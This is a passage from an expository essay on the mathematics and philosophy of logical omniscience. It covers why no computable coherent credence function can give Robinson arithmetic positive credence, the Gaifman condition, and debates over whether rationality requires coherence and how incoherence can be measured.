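
The seven axioms make up Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which Raphael Robinson introduced in 1950. Writing Sx for the number after x, they are:

1. 0 is not Sx for any x.
2. If Sx = Sy, then x = y.
3. Every x other than 0 is Sy for some y.
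4. x + 0 = x.
5. x + Sy = S(x + y).
6. x × 0 = 0.
7. x × Sy = (x × y) + x.

Q has no induction, so it cannot prove that x + y always equals y + x. But it proves the result of any particular calculation, and therefore proves every true Σ1 sentence. Because Q has only seven axioms, we can join them into one sentence, q. The theorem is that *no program can compute a coherent credence function that gives q a positive credence*.

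### Two sets that no program can separate

A separator would be a program that answers "yes" to every sentence that Q proves, "no" to every sentence that Q refutes, and either "yes" or "no" to every sentence that Q leaves open. This is easier than deciding what Q proves, but it is still impossible.

For any program e, let A(e) be the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a run of e on its own code that ends with output 1, and no smaller number codes such a run that ends with output 0".

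Suppose the run ends with output 1, and let k be its code. Q proves by calculation that k codes this run and that no smaller number codes a run with output 0, so Q proves A(e). Now suppose the run ends with output 0, and let k be its code. Q proves by calculation that no number up to k codes a run with output 1. Any number above k fails the second half of A(e), because k is smaller and codes a run with output 0. So Q refutes A(e). Without the second half, Q might be unable to rule out a run with output 1 coded by some extra object beyond the ordinary numbers.

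If a separator existed, we could write a program d that takes the code of a program e, passes A(e) to the separator, and outputs 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Suppose we run d on its own code. If the output is 1, then Q proves A(d), so the separator returns "yes" and the output is 0. If the output is 0, then Q refutes A(d), so the separator returns "no" and the output is 1. Both cases are contradictory, and d always outputs 0 or 1, so no separator exists.

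### Why rounding does not help

A computable coherent function c with a positive credence in q would give a separator. Suppose c(q) = 0.01. If Q proves A, then "A and q" is equivalent to q and has credence 0.01. If Q refutes A, then "A and q" is a contradiction and has credence 0. A program could therefore compute c(A and q) to within 0.004 and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.005 and "no" otherwise. The same method works for any positive credence in q, with the cutoff and error bound scaled to match.

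For regular functions in propositional logic, the obstacle was having to distinguish 0 from extremely small credences, and rounding could remove it. Here the gap between the two cases is always c(q), however long the sentence A is. The theorem also holds without any conjecture like P ≠ NP, even if the program has unlimited time and memory.

### Coherent functions that a program can compute

The theorem is false without the condition about q, because a structure with a single object provides a counterexample. Some statements of the theorem omit the condition. Abram Demski, for example, writes in *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* that no computable probability distribution can be coherent with respect to first-order logic.

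Let the structure's only object be 0, so that S0, 0 + 0 and 0 × 0 all equal 0. With only one object, "for all x" and "there exists x" mean the same thing, so a program can evaluate any sentence by deleting the quantifiers, replacing every variable with 0, counting every equation as true and applying the rules for the connectives. Let c give credence 1 to the sentences that come out true and 0 to the others. Because c describes a structure, it is coherent and gives credence 1 to every valid sentence. It is the first-order counterpart of the one-row function for propositional logic. However, c also gives credence 1 to 2 + 2 = 5 and, because 0 is its own successor, credence 0 to q.

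This does not conflict with the undecidability of validity. The function gives credence 1 to every valid sentence but also to many others, so computing it does not reveal which sentences are valid. Mercier and colleagues pass over this when they remark that a function certain of all of PA's theorems must have some means of determining what is a theorem. They are right that no such function is computable, but proving it takes more than the undecidability of theoremhood. The proof needs the stronger fact that no program can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

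Some computable coherent functions are much more accurate about arithmetic than the one-object function. Tarski found a method for deciding which first-order sentences about addition and multiplication are true of the real numbers, so a computable function can assign credence 1 to those sentences and 0 to the rest. If Sx means x + 1, the real numbers satisfy every axiom of Q except the first, which fails because −1 + 1 = 0. The function assigns credence 1 to 2 + 2 = 4 and is correct about every other particular sum and product. It also assigns credence 1 to the sentence that some number multiplied by itself gives 2, which is false of the natural numbers.

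Another method, which Mojżesz Presburger published in 1929, decides every sentence about the natural numbers that mentions addition but not multiplication. If we declare every product to be 0, we obtain a computable coherent function that is certain of the first six axioms and wrong only about the seventh. Any computable coherent function that is certain of six of the axioms must be certain that the remaining one is false, and no evidence could correct the mistake.

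### Why Peano arithmetic offers no escape

PA proves all seven axioms of Q, so any function that meets the proof standard gives q credence 1 and is not computable. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues state this result in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) for coherence relative to a theory such as PA.

Picking one convenient structure does not work for PA. For any structure that satisfies PA, the sentences true in it form a complete consistent extension of PA, meaning a consistent set that includes PA's theorems and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. If a program could compute such a set, it could list the members as axioms. By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, the resulting theory could neither prove nor refute some sentence, which contradicts its completeness.

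According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Gaifman showed in 1964 that any function coherent relative to a theory is a weighted mixture of the theory's complete consistent extensions. A mixture can be computable even when most of its parts are not, as with the fair-coin function, which averages over infinite sequences of truth values.

Mercier and colleagues show that no mixture of complete consistent extensions of PA is computable, because a program could recover a single extension from a computable mixture. The program would go through all sentences in order, accepting each one or its negation. For each sentence A, it would compute two credences with increasing precision, one in the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far with A and one in their conjunction with not-A, until it found that one of these was above 0. It would then accept A or not-A accordingly. The search always ends, because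 the two credences add up to the credence in the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far, which is positive. The accepted sentences never contradict PA, since a conjunction that PA refutes has credence 0. The program would therefore compute a complete consistent extension of PA, which is impossible.

Tossing coins does not help either. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a program with access to random tosses has probability 0 of producing a complete consistent extension of PA. Suppose the probability were positive. Then, by a standard result about probability, some finite series of opening tosses would raise the chance of success above 2/3. Given a sentence, we could simulate all the ways the tosses might continue until runs with a total probability above 2/3 had answered whether the sentence belongs to the extension. The unsuccessful runs have a total probability below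 1/3, so the majority would be right about every sentence that PA proves or refutes. PA proves whatever Q proves and refutes whatever Q refutes, so the majority's answers would give us a separator.

### Credences that a program can compute in the limit

Although no program can compute a function that meets the proof standard, some arithmetical formulas define one. Mercier and colleagues use a construction that goes back to Adolf Lindenbaum. They go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case they accept its negation. They then give credence 1 to every accepted sentence and 0 to the rest.

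A program cannot carry out these instructions, because it cannot tell in general that no refutation exists. It can instead accept a sentence provisionally, search for a refutation, and revise its decisions whenever it finds one. It revises its decision about each sentence only finitely often, so every credence eventually settles. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called limit computable, and logical inductors have limits of this kind. Logicians write Δn for the level of whatever has both a Σn and a Πn definition. Computable functions are Δ1, and limit computable functions are Δ2.

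The order of the sentences matters a great deal. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first, the construction accepts it, because PA cannot refute it.

Evidence also cannot change credences of 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore run the construction several times from different empirical starting points, such as "toss 1 lands heads" and "toss 1 lands tails", and average the results. The average is still Δ2, and evidence about the tosses can change it.

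They doubt that such functions are much use to a reasoner. The program's current estimate is never guaranteed to be close to the final credence, or even to err in a known direction. Many statistical methods are also justified by their long-run behavior, but statisticians can often say how fast those methods converge.

A program that supplied rising lower limits converging on every credence would be more useful, but Mercier and colleagues prove that this is impossible too. Coherence requires that c(A) = 1 − c(not-A), so subtracting a lower limit for c(not-A) from 1 gives an upper limit for c(A). The program's limits would therefore close in on c(A) from both sides, which would make the function computable after all.

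### The Gaifman condition

A coherent reasoner's credence in "every natural number has F" can't exceed its credence in "0 through n all have F" for any n, because the first claim entails the second. The Gaifman condition also requires the credence in the general claim to equal the limit of the credences in these conjunctions as n grows.

The Gaifman condition matters for learning from examples. Suppose a reasoner's credence in "every number has F" is 0.1. After the reasoner observes that 0 to n have F, this credence becomes 0.1 divided by the earlier credence that 0 to n all have F. Under the Gaifman condition, the divisor falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so the credence approaches 1. Coherence alone also allows a divisor that never falls below 0.2, in which case the credence never exceeds 0.5, however many examples the reasoner observes.

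Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true and that a reasoner meets the proof standard. PA proves each case of the conjecture, so the reasoner gives credence 1 to every finite conjunction of cases. The Gaifman condition then requires credence 1 in the conjecture itself, even if PA cannot prove it. For the same reason, every other true Π1 sentence gets credence 1, and every false Σ1 sentence gets credence 0.

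The next level follows from this one. If the twin prime conjecture is true, each claim of the form "there is a pair above n" is a true Σ1 sentence with credence 1, so the whole conjecture also gets credence 1. If it is false, one of these claims has credence 0, and so does the conjecture. Mercier and colleagues repeat this argument at every level and conclude that a function that meets both the proof standard and the Gaifman condition must give credence 1 to every arithmetical truth. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define such a function. The limit computable functions described above therefore all violate the Gaifman condition.

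The argument does not need all of PA. If a coherent function satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives q positive credence, then conditionalizing on q makes it certain of every arithmetical truth, so no arithmetical formula defines the original function either.

### Does a fixed set of objects entail the condition?

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, build the Gaifman condition into their definition of probability. In every world they consider, the objects are the natural numbers and arithmetic has its standard meaning, so worlds differ only in empirical facts such as H(n), "toss n lands heads". A probability must assign credence 1 to every sentence true in all these worlds. If two sentences are never true together, the credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of their credences. A probability must also satisfy the Gaifman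 condition.

Mercier and colleagues argue that the last clause is redundant because, once every object has a name, the other clauses entail the Gaifman condition. Their proof has a gap. They convert credences into a countably additive measure and cite Gaifman and Snir for this step, but Gaifman and Snir prove it only for functions that already satisfy the Gaifman condition.

De Finetti's lottery shows that a finitely additive credence function can violate the Gaifman condition even when every object has a name. A reasoner is certain that some ticket wins but gives credence 0 to "ticket n wins" for each n. Any finitely many of these credences are correct in some world where a ticket with a higher number wins, and this is enough for some finitely additive function to have all of them. The Gaifman condition fails because "no ticket wins" has credence 0 while each finite conjunction of sentences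 of the form "ticket n does not win" has credence 1.

Fixing the set of named objects entails the Gaifman condition if axiom 3 extends to infinitely many cases, an extension de Finetti rejected. With or without this extension, the earlier result holds that no arithmetical formula defines a function that meets the truth standard.

### How complex the credences must be

No formula defines a Gaifman–Snir probability for all sentences at once, but formulas can define its values at particular levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Gaifman and Snir show that, for m ≥ 1, the credences in Σm sentences are never simpler than Δm+1. An arithmetical sentence is true exactly when its credence is above 1/2, so any definition of these credences also defines truth for Σm sentences, which has no Δm definition. For example, anyone who could compute the credences in Σ1 sentences could decide which programs halt.

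This limit is exact for many ordinary probabilities. If a program can compute the credences in simple empirical sentences, as with independent tosses of a fair coin, then the credences in Σm sentences are Δm+1.

Even probabilities that are definable only in Gaifman and Snir's modest sense, through their credences in simple empirical sentences, have a blind spot. *There is one consistent sentence to which every definable probability gives credence 0.*

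The sentence, T, states that the tosses encode arithmetical truth, with heads on toss n exactly when n is the code of a true arithmetical sentence. No arithmetical formula can express truth, but a formula that mentions the tosses can state the rules that truth obeys:

- Toss n lands heads only if n is the code of an arithmetical sentence.
- The toss for a simple equation lands heads if and only if the equation is correct.
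- The toss for "not-A" lands heads if and only if the toss for A lands tails.
- The toss for "A and B" lands heads if and only if the tosses for A and B both do.
- The toss for "for all x, F(x)" lands heads if and only if the tosses for F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on all do.

The conjunction of these rules, T, is Π2, and it is consistent because the tosses could fall that way. Suppose a definable probability gave T a positive credence, and let a be the code of an arithmetical sentence A. If A is true, T entails heads on toss a, so "T and H(a)" has the same credence as T. If A is false, "T and H(a)" has credence 0. A single formula can define the credences of all sentences of this form, because their quantifier complexity is low, so it would also define arithmetical truth. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so T has credence 0.

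Gaifman and Snir also adapt an argument of Hilary Putnam's to show that every computable probability is dogmatic about some computable pattern, meaning that it gives the pattern credence 0 even though the pattern is possible. If a probability's credences about coin tosses are computable, a program can use them to predict each toss in turn. The program computes the credence in heads given that all earlier predictions were right, then predicts heads if this credence is about 1/2 or lower, and tails otherwise. Even with rounding error, the credence in the next prediction, given that the earlier ones were right, never exceeds 0.6. The credence that the first n predictions are all right is therefore at most 0.6ⁿ, and the credence that every toss follows the pattern is 0. A reasoner who used this probability would still give the next prediction a credence of at most 0.6 after seeing a million correct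 ones, although a short program generates the whole sequence.

More complex probabilities can be less dogmatic. For every n, Gaifman and Snir construct a Δₙ₊₁ probability that gives positive credence to every sentence that has positive credence under some Δₙ probability. But every definable probability is still somewhat dogmatic, since it gives credence 0 to T.

### An existence proof

Credence functions can be much less dogmatic if they need not be definable. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) look for probabilities that satisfy the Gaifman condition and rule out as little as possible. They work in higher-order logic, which has variables for properties and functions as well as objects.

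Full regularity, which requires positive credence in every satisfiable sentence, conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Consider the sentence "0 has F, Sx has F whenever x does, and something lacks F". It is satisfiable because a structure can contain extra objects that can't be reached by counting up from 0. But the first two parts entail that every named number has F, so their conjunction with "n lacks F" has credence 0 for each named number n. The Gaifman condition then gives the whole sentence credence 0.

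Hutter and colleagues prove that the Gaifman condition is compatible with a weaker form of regularity, which covers only sentences that are true in some structure where, roughly speaking, every object has a name. One way to show this is to list all such sentences, choose such a structure for each, and mix the structures with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture gives every sentence on the list positive credence, and it satisfies the Gaifman condition because each structure does. It can also learn any general claim on the list from examples, because its initial credence in the claim is positive.

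No program could follow this recipe, because it would have to determine which sentences belong on the list. In the language of arithmetic, the function gives q a positive credence, since q is true of the natural numbers and each of them has a name. By the argument about the Gaifman condition and q, no arithmetical formula defines the function.

### The price of believing every true Π1 sentence

A reasoner might drop the full Gaifman condition and aim only to become certain of every true Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a result about this weaker goal in 2013. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, becoming certain in this way, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces the reasoner's limiting credences in some short true Π2 sentences to be arbitrarily low.

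Three assumptions are enough to derive a conclusion of this kind:

1. The credences are limit computable.
2. Every true Π1 sentence has credence 1.
3. If F(k) has credence 1 for some number k, so does "there exists x such that F(x)". If the negation of a sentence has credence 1, the sentence has credence 0.

A true Σ2 sentence has the form "there exists x such that for all y …", so it has an instance that is a true Π1 sentence. That instance has credence 1, so the Σ2 sentence does too. The negation of a false Π2 sentence is a true Σ2 sentence, so every false Π2 sentence has credence 0.

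Suppose every true Π2 sentence had a positive limiting credence. A Π2 sentence would then be true exactly when its limiting credence was positive, which happens when *there exist* a fraction 1/k and a stage N such that *for all* later stages the program's estimate is above 1/k. This would be a Σ2 definition of truth for Π2 sentences, which provably does not exist. So at least one true Π2 sentence has a limiting credence of 0.

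Sawin's theorem is probably not a special case of Gaifman and Snir's result about T. One reader raised the question in the comments on *some miri workshop stuff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and others gave this answer, which the definitions support. A Gaifman–Snir probability assigns probability 1 to every arithmetical truth from the start, so it never gives credence 0 to a true Π2 sentence of arithmetic, and T is about coin tosses.

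The same thread states the theorem for "logically coherent" distributions. If this means full coherence in first-order logic, no function satisfies all the assumptions. The axioms of Q follow from true Π1 sentences, so the function would be certain of q. We could then repeat the separator argument for programs that can consult a device that solves the halting problem. These programs can compute any limit computable function, and Q together with the true Π1 sentences is enough to verify any run that uses the device. The credences would again separate two sets that these programs cannot separate. Therefore, if a program's credences converge to a fully coherent function, some true Π1 sentence must have a limiting credence below 1.

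## Does rationality require logical omniscience?

Any program that computes coherent credences must give credence 0 to the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic. This limits what programs can do, but it does not settle what rationality requires, because a standard could be correct even if nobody could meet it. *Probabilism* is the view that rational credences obey the probability axioms. Its defenders support the demand for logical omniscience by citing the bad results of doubting a logical truth, or the obviousness of each step in a proof. Its critics reply that nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

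### Sure losses and needless inaccuracy

The Dutch book argument has three premises, in italics here with a comment on each:

1. *Someone with credence p in a sentence regards p as a fair price for a ticket on it.* De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, report that some philosophers dislike this starting point because they want to justify norms of belief without appealing to practical matters such as money.
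2. *If credences are incoherent, some combination of tickets at those prices loses in every logically possible case.* This is de Finetti's theorem, so it is not in dispute. Someone who sells a ticket on Peirce's Law for 0.6 loses 0.4 in all four rows of the truth table.
3. *Credences that lead to such a loss are irrational.* Hacking objected that a bettor is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than the bettor can be sure of winning.

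If a student sells that ticket to a classmate who has not finished the truth table either, the classmate can't be sure of winning. A logic teacher can. But the teacher could also be sure of winning a bet on last night's football match against a student who had not heard the result, and nobody would call that student irrational.

A defender of omniscience can answer that the student could find out about Peirce's Law just by thinking, while no amount of thought reveals a football result. This is a fair objection for Peirce's Law, whose truth table has only four rows, but a football result is far easier to find out than whether a formula with three hundred sentence letters is a tautology.

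James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument starts from the premise that accuracy is what makes a credence good, and it does not appeal to money. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects that being rational is not the same as being accurate. Fermat's Last Theorem was always true, but someone who believed it without knowing of any proof would not have been rational.

The argument also needs a measure of inaccuracy. A common choice is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Under this score and a wide class of other measures, for any incoherent assignment there is a single coherent assignment that is more accurate in every row. For example, credences of 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" are incoherent. The nearest coherent assignment, (17/30, 20/30, 7/30), has a lower Brier score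 in every row, by at least 1/300. For Peirce's Law, a credence of 0.6 scores 0.16 in every row and a credence of 1 scores 0.

The last premise is that credences are irrational if some other credences are more accurate in every possible case. Pettigrew answers it as Hacking answered the Dutch book argument, by asking which cases count. A student who has filled in only two rows of the truth table has not yet ruled out that Peirce's Law is false. If it were false, credence 1 would have an inaccuracy of 1 and credence 0.6 an inaccuracy of 0.36, so credence 1 is not more accurate in every case the student still has to consider.

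Pettigrew defends this choice of cases by first considering a much stricter one, in which only the actual world counts. Anyone whose choice turned out badly would then be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the best one. Counting only the logically possible cases is a milder form of the same mistake, because the student can't yet tell which cases those are. Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, adds that a concern for accuracy alone gives no reason to exclude cases that break classical logic. The argument therefore needs another reason to exclude them.

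Hacking and Pettigrew do not count people as irrational for failing to work out a logical fact. Without some further condition, their reply also applies to someone who misses the most obvious conclusion, even though missing it does seem irrational.

### From obvious steps to every consequence

Dogramaci discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Cherry shares the belief about cubs but has no idea that Kelly is near one, so she does not conclude that Kelly is in danger either. Kelly's failure is a serious lapse of rationality, and Cherry has made no mistake. Christensen concluded that someone who eliminated every lapse like Kelly's would, in the limit, be logically omniscient. The argument runs as follows:

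1. *A rational person accepts whatever follows by one simple step from what they already accept.* Gilbert Harman objected that this would clutter the mind with useless conclusions, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese".
2. *Chains of simple steps reach every logical consequence.* For first-order logic, this is true by the completeness theorem. But no such chains lead from the axioms of PA to every arithmetical truth, so the argument cannot support the truth standard.
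3. *If rationality requires each step in a chain, it requires the conclusion at the end.* The chain may be too long for anyone to follow, and a person may have no way of finding it.

Dogramaci follows Harman in limiting the requirement to conclusions a person is interested in, or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, which explains her lapse without requiring omniscience. The restriction also stops the requirement from extending through longer chains of inference. Most of the intermediate results in a long proof aren't interesting in themselves, and someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true usually can't tell beforehand which of them lead to it.

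Christensen also compared ideal rationality to ideal chess, which even Garry Kasparov cannot play. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move on every turn, while a believer can decline to form an opinion. This reply helps less with Savage's bettor, who has to price a bet on a digit of π.

George Boolos showed in 1987 how long a chain of simple steps can be. His premises are three short equations for a function f that grows extremely fast, together with the claims that 1 has a certain property and that the successor of anything with the property has it too. One could in principle reach his conclusion, that f(5, 5) has the property, by counting up from 1. But Boolos proved that every derivation in a standard first-order system has more symbols than the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. A person can still prove the conclusion in about a page by using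 stronger principles about properties in general.

Doubt also accumulates over the steps of a proof. Someone with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. That person can reasonably be almost certain of each step and still seriously doubt the proof.

Even short proofs can be hard to find. Because validity is undecidable, people who search for a proof of a sentence without success may not know whether, by this argument, rationality requires them to accept it.

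### Three readings of "ought implies can"

The argument against requiring logical omniscience is that nobody ought to do what they cannot do, and nobody can be logically omniscient. Whether the second premise is true depends on what "can" means. It could mean that the reasoner can compute suitable credences with the resources it has, that a program with unlimited time could compute them, or only that a function with those values exists.

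Coherence alone is sometimes easy to achieve, but the function that puts all its weight on one truth-table row is extremely dogmatic. The table below therefore covers coherent credences that avoid the worst dogmatism, where q is the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic.

| Meaning of "can" | Propositional: coherent and regular | First-order: coherent, with positive credence in q | Arithmetic: coherent and certain of all that PA proves |
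|---|---|---|---|
| affordable | not if P ≠ NP | no | no |
| computable | yes | no | no |
| possible in principle | yes | yes | yes |

If "can" in "ought implies can" means possible in principle, the argument against requiring omniscience fails, because coherent probability functions exist. If it means feasible with the reasoner's time and equipment, the argument is strong, but what rationality requires then varies with those resources. Reading "can" as "computable" avoids this variation but excuses far fewer failures of omniscience. A program could compute any digit of π or check whether any formula with 300 sentence letters is a tautology, so Savage's bettor, who must bet on a remote digit of π, would still have to be certain of it.

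Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, rejects the other premise, at least for judgments of rationality. People call the beliefs of someone with paranoid schizophrenia irrational without implying that the person could do better.

### Omniscience as an ideal

On this view, coherence is one end of a scale. Christensen compares it to perfect efficiency in cars, which no car can reach, although a more efficient car is better, other things being equal. Complete freedom from wishful thinking may also be out of human reach, but it is still a sensible standard for judging beliefs.

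Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that rationality requires logical omniscience and that ordinary judgments of rationality support this. He claims that justification for believing a logical truth comes from the logical facts themselves, not from anything in the believer's experience. On this view, a student would have justification for being certain of Peirce's Law before writing any row of its truth table.

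Dogramaci distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". A theory can idealize by ignoring limits on memory and speed, as physicists ignore friction. This makes the theory simpler but gives no reason to accept its absurd results. An ideally rational person can also mean someone who follows every norm of rationality perfectly. Such a person would be logically omniscient only if some norm required people to carry out every possible calculation, and Dogramaci finds none. Calculating as fast as possible therefore doesn't make someone ideally rational.

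Christensen raises a different problem for the ideal. In his example, someone proves a theorem of logic after having coffee with a friend, and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague then reports that the friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes 99 per cent of people who take it to make reasoning errors they do not notice, and the rest are immune. Even if the prover is immune and the proof is correct, remaining certain of the theorem would be irrational. But the theorem is a logical truth, so coherence requires credence 1 in it.

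Milder doubts have the same effect. Anyone who has made mistakes balancing a chequebook has some reason to be less than certain of a long proof. In these cases the person may be able to be certain, but should not be. Christensen concludes that ideals of rationality can conflict, because respecting logic may require ignoring evidence about one's own reliability.

*Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* by Skipper argues against both Christensen and Smithies and concludes that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience. One objection to Smithies is that his view leads people to assume irrationally that they got lucky. In the coffee case, the prover could stay certain of the theorem only by assuming that the drug had done no harm this time.

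### Commitments and guidance

Isaac Levi kept the demand for logical omniscience without blaming people who fall short of it, by distinguishing their commitments from their performance. Someone who fully believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, much as a borrower owes interest before calculating it. Performance is what the person recognizes and acts on, and it always falls short of the commitment. The commitment gives people reason to improve their performance as far as they can, for example through training or by using computers.

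Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) instead treats limited deductive power as part of the reasoner's situation. Someone who can't compute a digit of π lacks information, just like someone who hasn't seen the forecast, and needs a reasonable credence in the meantime. Levi's commitment doesn't help here, because it is to one particular digit and the bettor doesn't know which. A bettor who spreads credence evenly over the ten digits falls short of that commitment, as does one who is almost certain of 7 because it is a lucky number, but any theory of how to bet has to distinguish between them.

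### Norms for bounded reasoners

Jennifer Carr defends ideal norms by criticizing theories of bounded rationality, a dispute summarized in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026). These theories usually excuse people for having a small memory or thinking slowly, but not for implicit bias or delusional reasoning, although all of these are human limitations. Carr argues that only convention determines which limitations count as excuses, and that ideal norms avoid this problem by excusing none of them.

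David Thorstad replies that the line can follow a person's cognitive architecture, the capacities that stay fixed over time. The size of working memory is part of the architecture, but the beliefs held there at a given moment are not. Thorstad accepts that what is rational will then differ from person to person. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) answers Carr differently. It argues that a norm is robust only if results from idealized settings also hold in other settings, so even defenders of robust norms need non-ideal epistemology.

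A common compromise is that bounded reasoners should be as coherent as they can. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad argues that extra coherence often reduces accuracy. For example, one quick rule for judging which of two cities is larger checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has an airport, and stops at the first clue that favours either city. A more careful rule continues until one city is two clues ahead, so that a single unusual clue is less likely to mislead. But with three cities, this rule can be incoherent, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

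This is compatible with the theorem behind the accuracy argument. For every incoherent assignment, some coherent one is more accurate in every case, but the reasoner may lack the computational resources to find it.

### Norms limited to what is computable

Lopez-Wild looks for a middle way between Carr and Thorstad by holding that a norm applies to real reasoners only if some Turing machine could satisfy it. This standard ignores differences in speed and memory, so it is the same for everyone. Belot (2023), in *That Does Not Compute*, similarly counts it against a theory of chance if the theory makes a norm of rationality impossible for computable agents to satisfy. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, also argue that computable probability is a good model of more realistic reasoners.

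Lopez-Wild's main theorem is that computable credences must satisfy countable additivity, which extends axiom 3 to infinitely many cases. De Finetti rejected this extension. The theorem concerns credences in sets of possibilities, and its proof assumes that a program receives each set as an endless list of facts about what the set includes and excludes.

No program that reads a set ticket by ticket can compute the credences for de Finetti's infinite lottery, which are 0 for every finite set of tickets and 1 for the set of all tickets. To estimate the credence in the set of all tickets to within 0.4, the program has to answer after reading finitely many tickets, say 1 to m. It would read the same facts about the set containing only tickets 1 to m, so it would give the same answer for both sets, but no number is within 0.4 of both 0 and 1. More generally, computable functions are continuous,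 so if credences are computable, the credences in a growing series of sets must approach the credence in their union.

The theorem depends on this way of presenting the sets, which Lopez-Wild defends as the most common choice for ordered collections. A sentence, by contrast, reaches the program whole. Consider the claims that we can build from "ticket n wins" with "not", "and" and "or", when exactly one ticket wins. A program can pick a number higher than any in the claim, and give credence 1 if the claim would be true with that ticket as the winner and 0 otherwise. These credences are coherent, and every ticket gets credence 0, as de Finetti wanted. *So computable credences in sentences need not be countably additive.*

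Lopez-Wild assumes that bounded reasoners should be coherent and concludes that their credences should be countably additive. For sentences of arithmetic, the computability test counts against that assumption. No program can be coherent and give q a positive credence, so by that test anyone who takes the axioms of arithmetic seriously would not have to be coherent. The conflict does not arise when credences apply to sets of possibilities. Equivalent sentences describe the same set, so that model already assumes logical omniscience.

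Updating can also be uncomputable. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy 2010) constructs computable joint distributions whose conditional distributions no program can compute. This problem does not arise when the evidence E is a single sentence with positive credence, because the new credence in A is then c(A and E) divided by c(E), which a program can compute whenever it can compute c.

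### Measuring the distance from coherence

If coherence is an ideal to approach, we need a way to measure how far someone is from it. De Bona and Staffel measure incoherence as the distance from a credence assignment to the nearest coherent one. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares some ways of defining this distance. One is to add up how much each credence must change. This distance equals the largest loss that a Dutch book can guarantee if no stake exceeds 1. Without that limit, a bookmaker could make any sure loss as large as desired.

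Credences of 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" become coherent if the last one is raised to 0.3. Their distance from coherence is therefore 0.1, which is also the sure loss in the earlier Dutch book. A credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law is at distance 0.4.

The measure also applies when incoherent people learn something. Suppose Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The usual rule for updating is undefined for incoherent credences like these. If they learn B, Jane plans to adopt credence 0.5 in A and Clara 0.3. Jane's plan seems better, since both women have equal credence in "A and B" and "not-A and B". De Bona and Staffel account for this by recommending plans that do not increase the possible sure loss. They intend this as a standard for judging updates, not as instructions that a person could follow directly.

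Becoming less incoherent does not always make credences more accurate. If A is true, credences of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in not-A are incoherent but far more accurate than the coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9. De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) proves that some ways of reducing incoherence do guarantee greater accuracy. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent assignment, provided the distance measure matches the accuracy measure.

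The measure gives odd results for claims that logic or arithmetic settles. If a bettor is certain of the relevant axioms, only one assignment of credences to the ten possible values of a digit of π is coherent, so the distance from coherence is the distance from the truth. A bettor who gives each value 1/10 is at distance 1.8. One who superstitiously gives 0.9 to 7 and divides the rest equally is at distance 0.2 if the digit is 7, and so counts as much closer to the ideal.

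The distance from coherence is also hard to compute. In propositional logic, credence 1 in a single sentence is at distance 0 if the sentence is satisfiable and 1 if it is not. Anyone who could always estimate the distance to within 0.4 could therefore decide satisfiability. Reasoners without the computing power to check whether their credences are coherent usually can't work out how incoherent they are either.

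For first-order sentences, a program can approximate from below how far a set of credences is from coherence. It removes patterns of truth values as it refutes them, and at each stage computes the distance from the credences to the nearest weighted average of the remaining patterns. Removing a pattern leaves fewer averages to choose from, so the distance never decreases. The distance is correct once the program has removed every unsatisfiable pattern.

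In the example about keys and door codes, the credences are 0.8 in "someone has a key", 0.7 in "every key-holder knows the code" and 0.4 in "someone knows the code". The estimated distance is 0 while all eight patterns are still available. It rises to 0.1 when the program refutes the pattern in which the first two sentences are true and the third is false, and later refutations do not change it.

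In general, though, the program can't determine when it has reached the final value, and no program can compute the distance in every case. For any Turing machine M, credence 1 in the sentence S(M) is at distance 0 if M never halts and at distance 1 if M halts. A program that estimated this distance to within 0.4 for every M would solve the halting problem.

The same method works for credences about arithmetic under the proof standard. Under the truth standard, no program can even produce rising estimates that converge to the distance. Credence 1 in an arithmetical sentence is at distance 1 if the sentence is false and 0 if it is true, so such a program could be used to list all the false sentences of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

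## Coherence relative to what a reasoner has worked out

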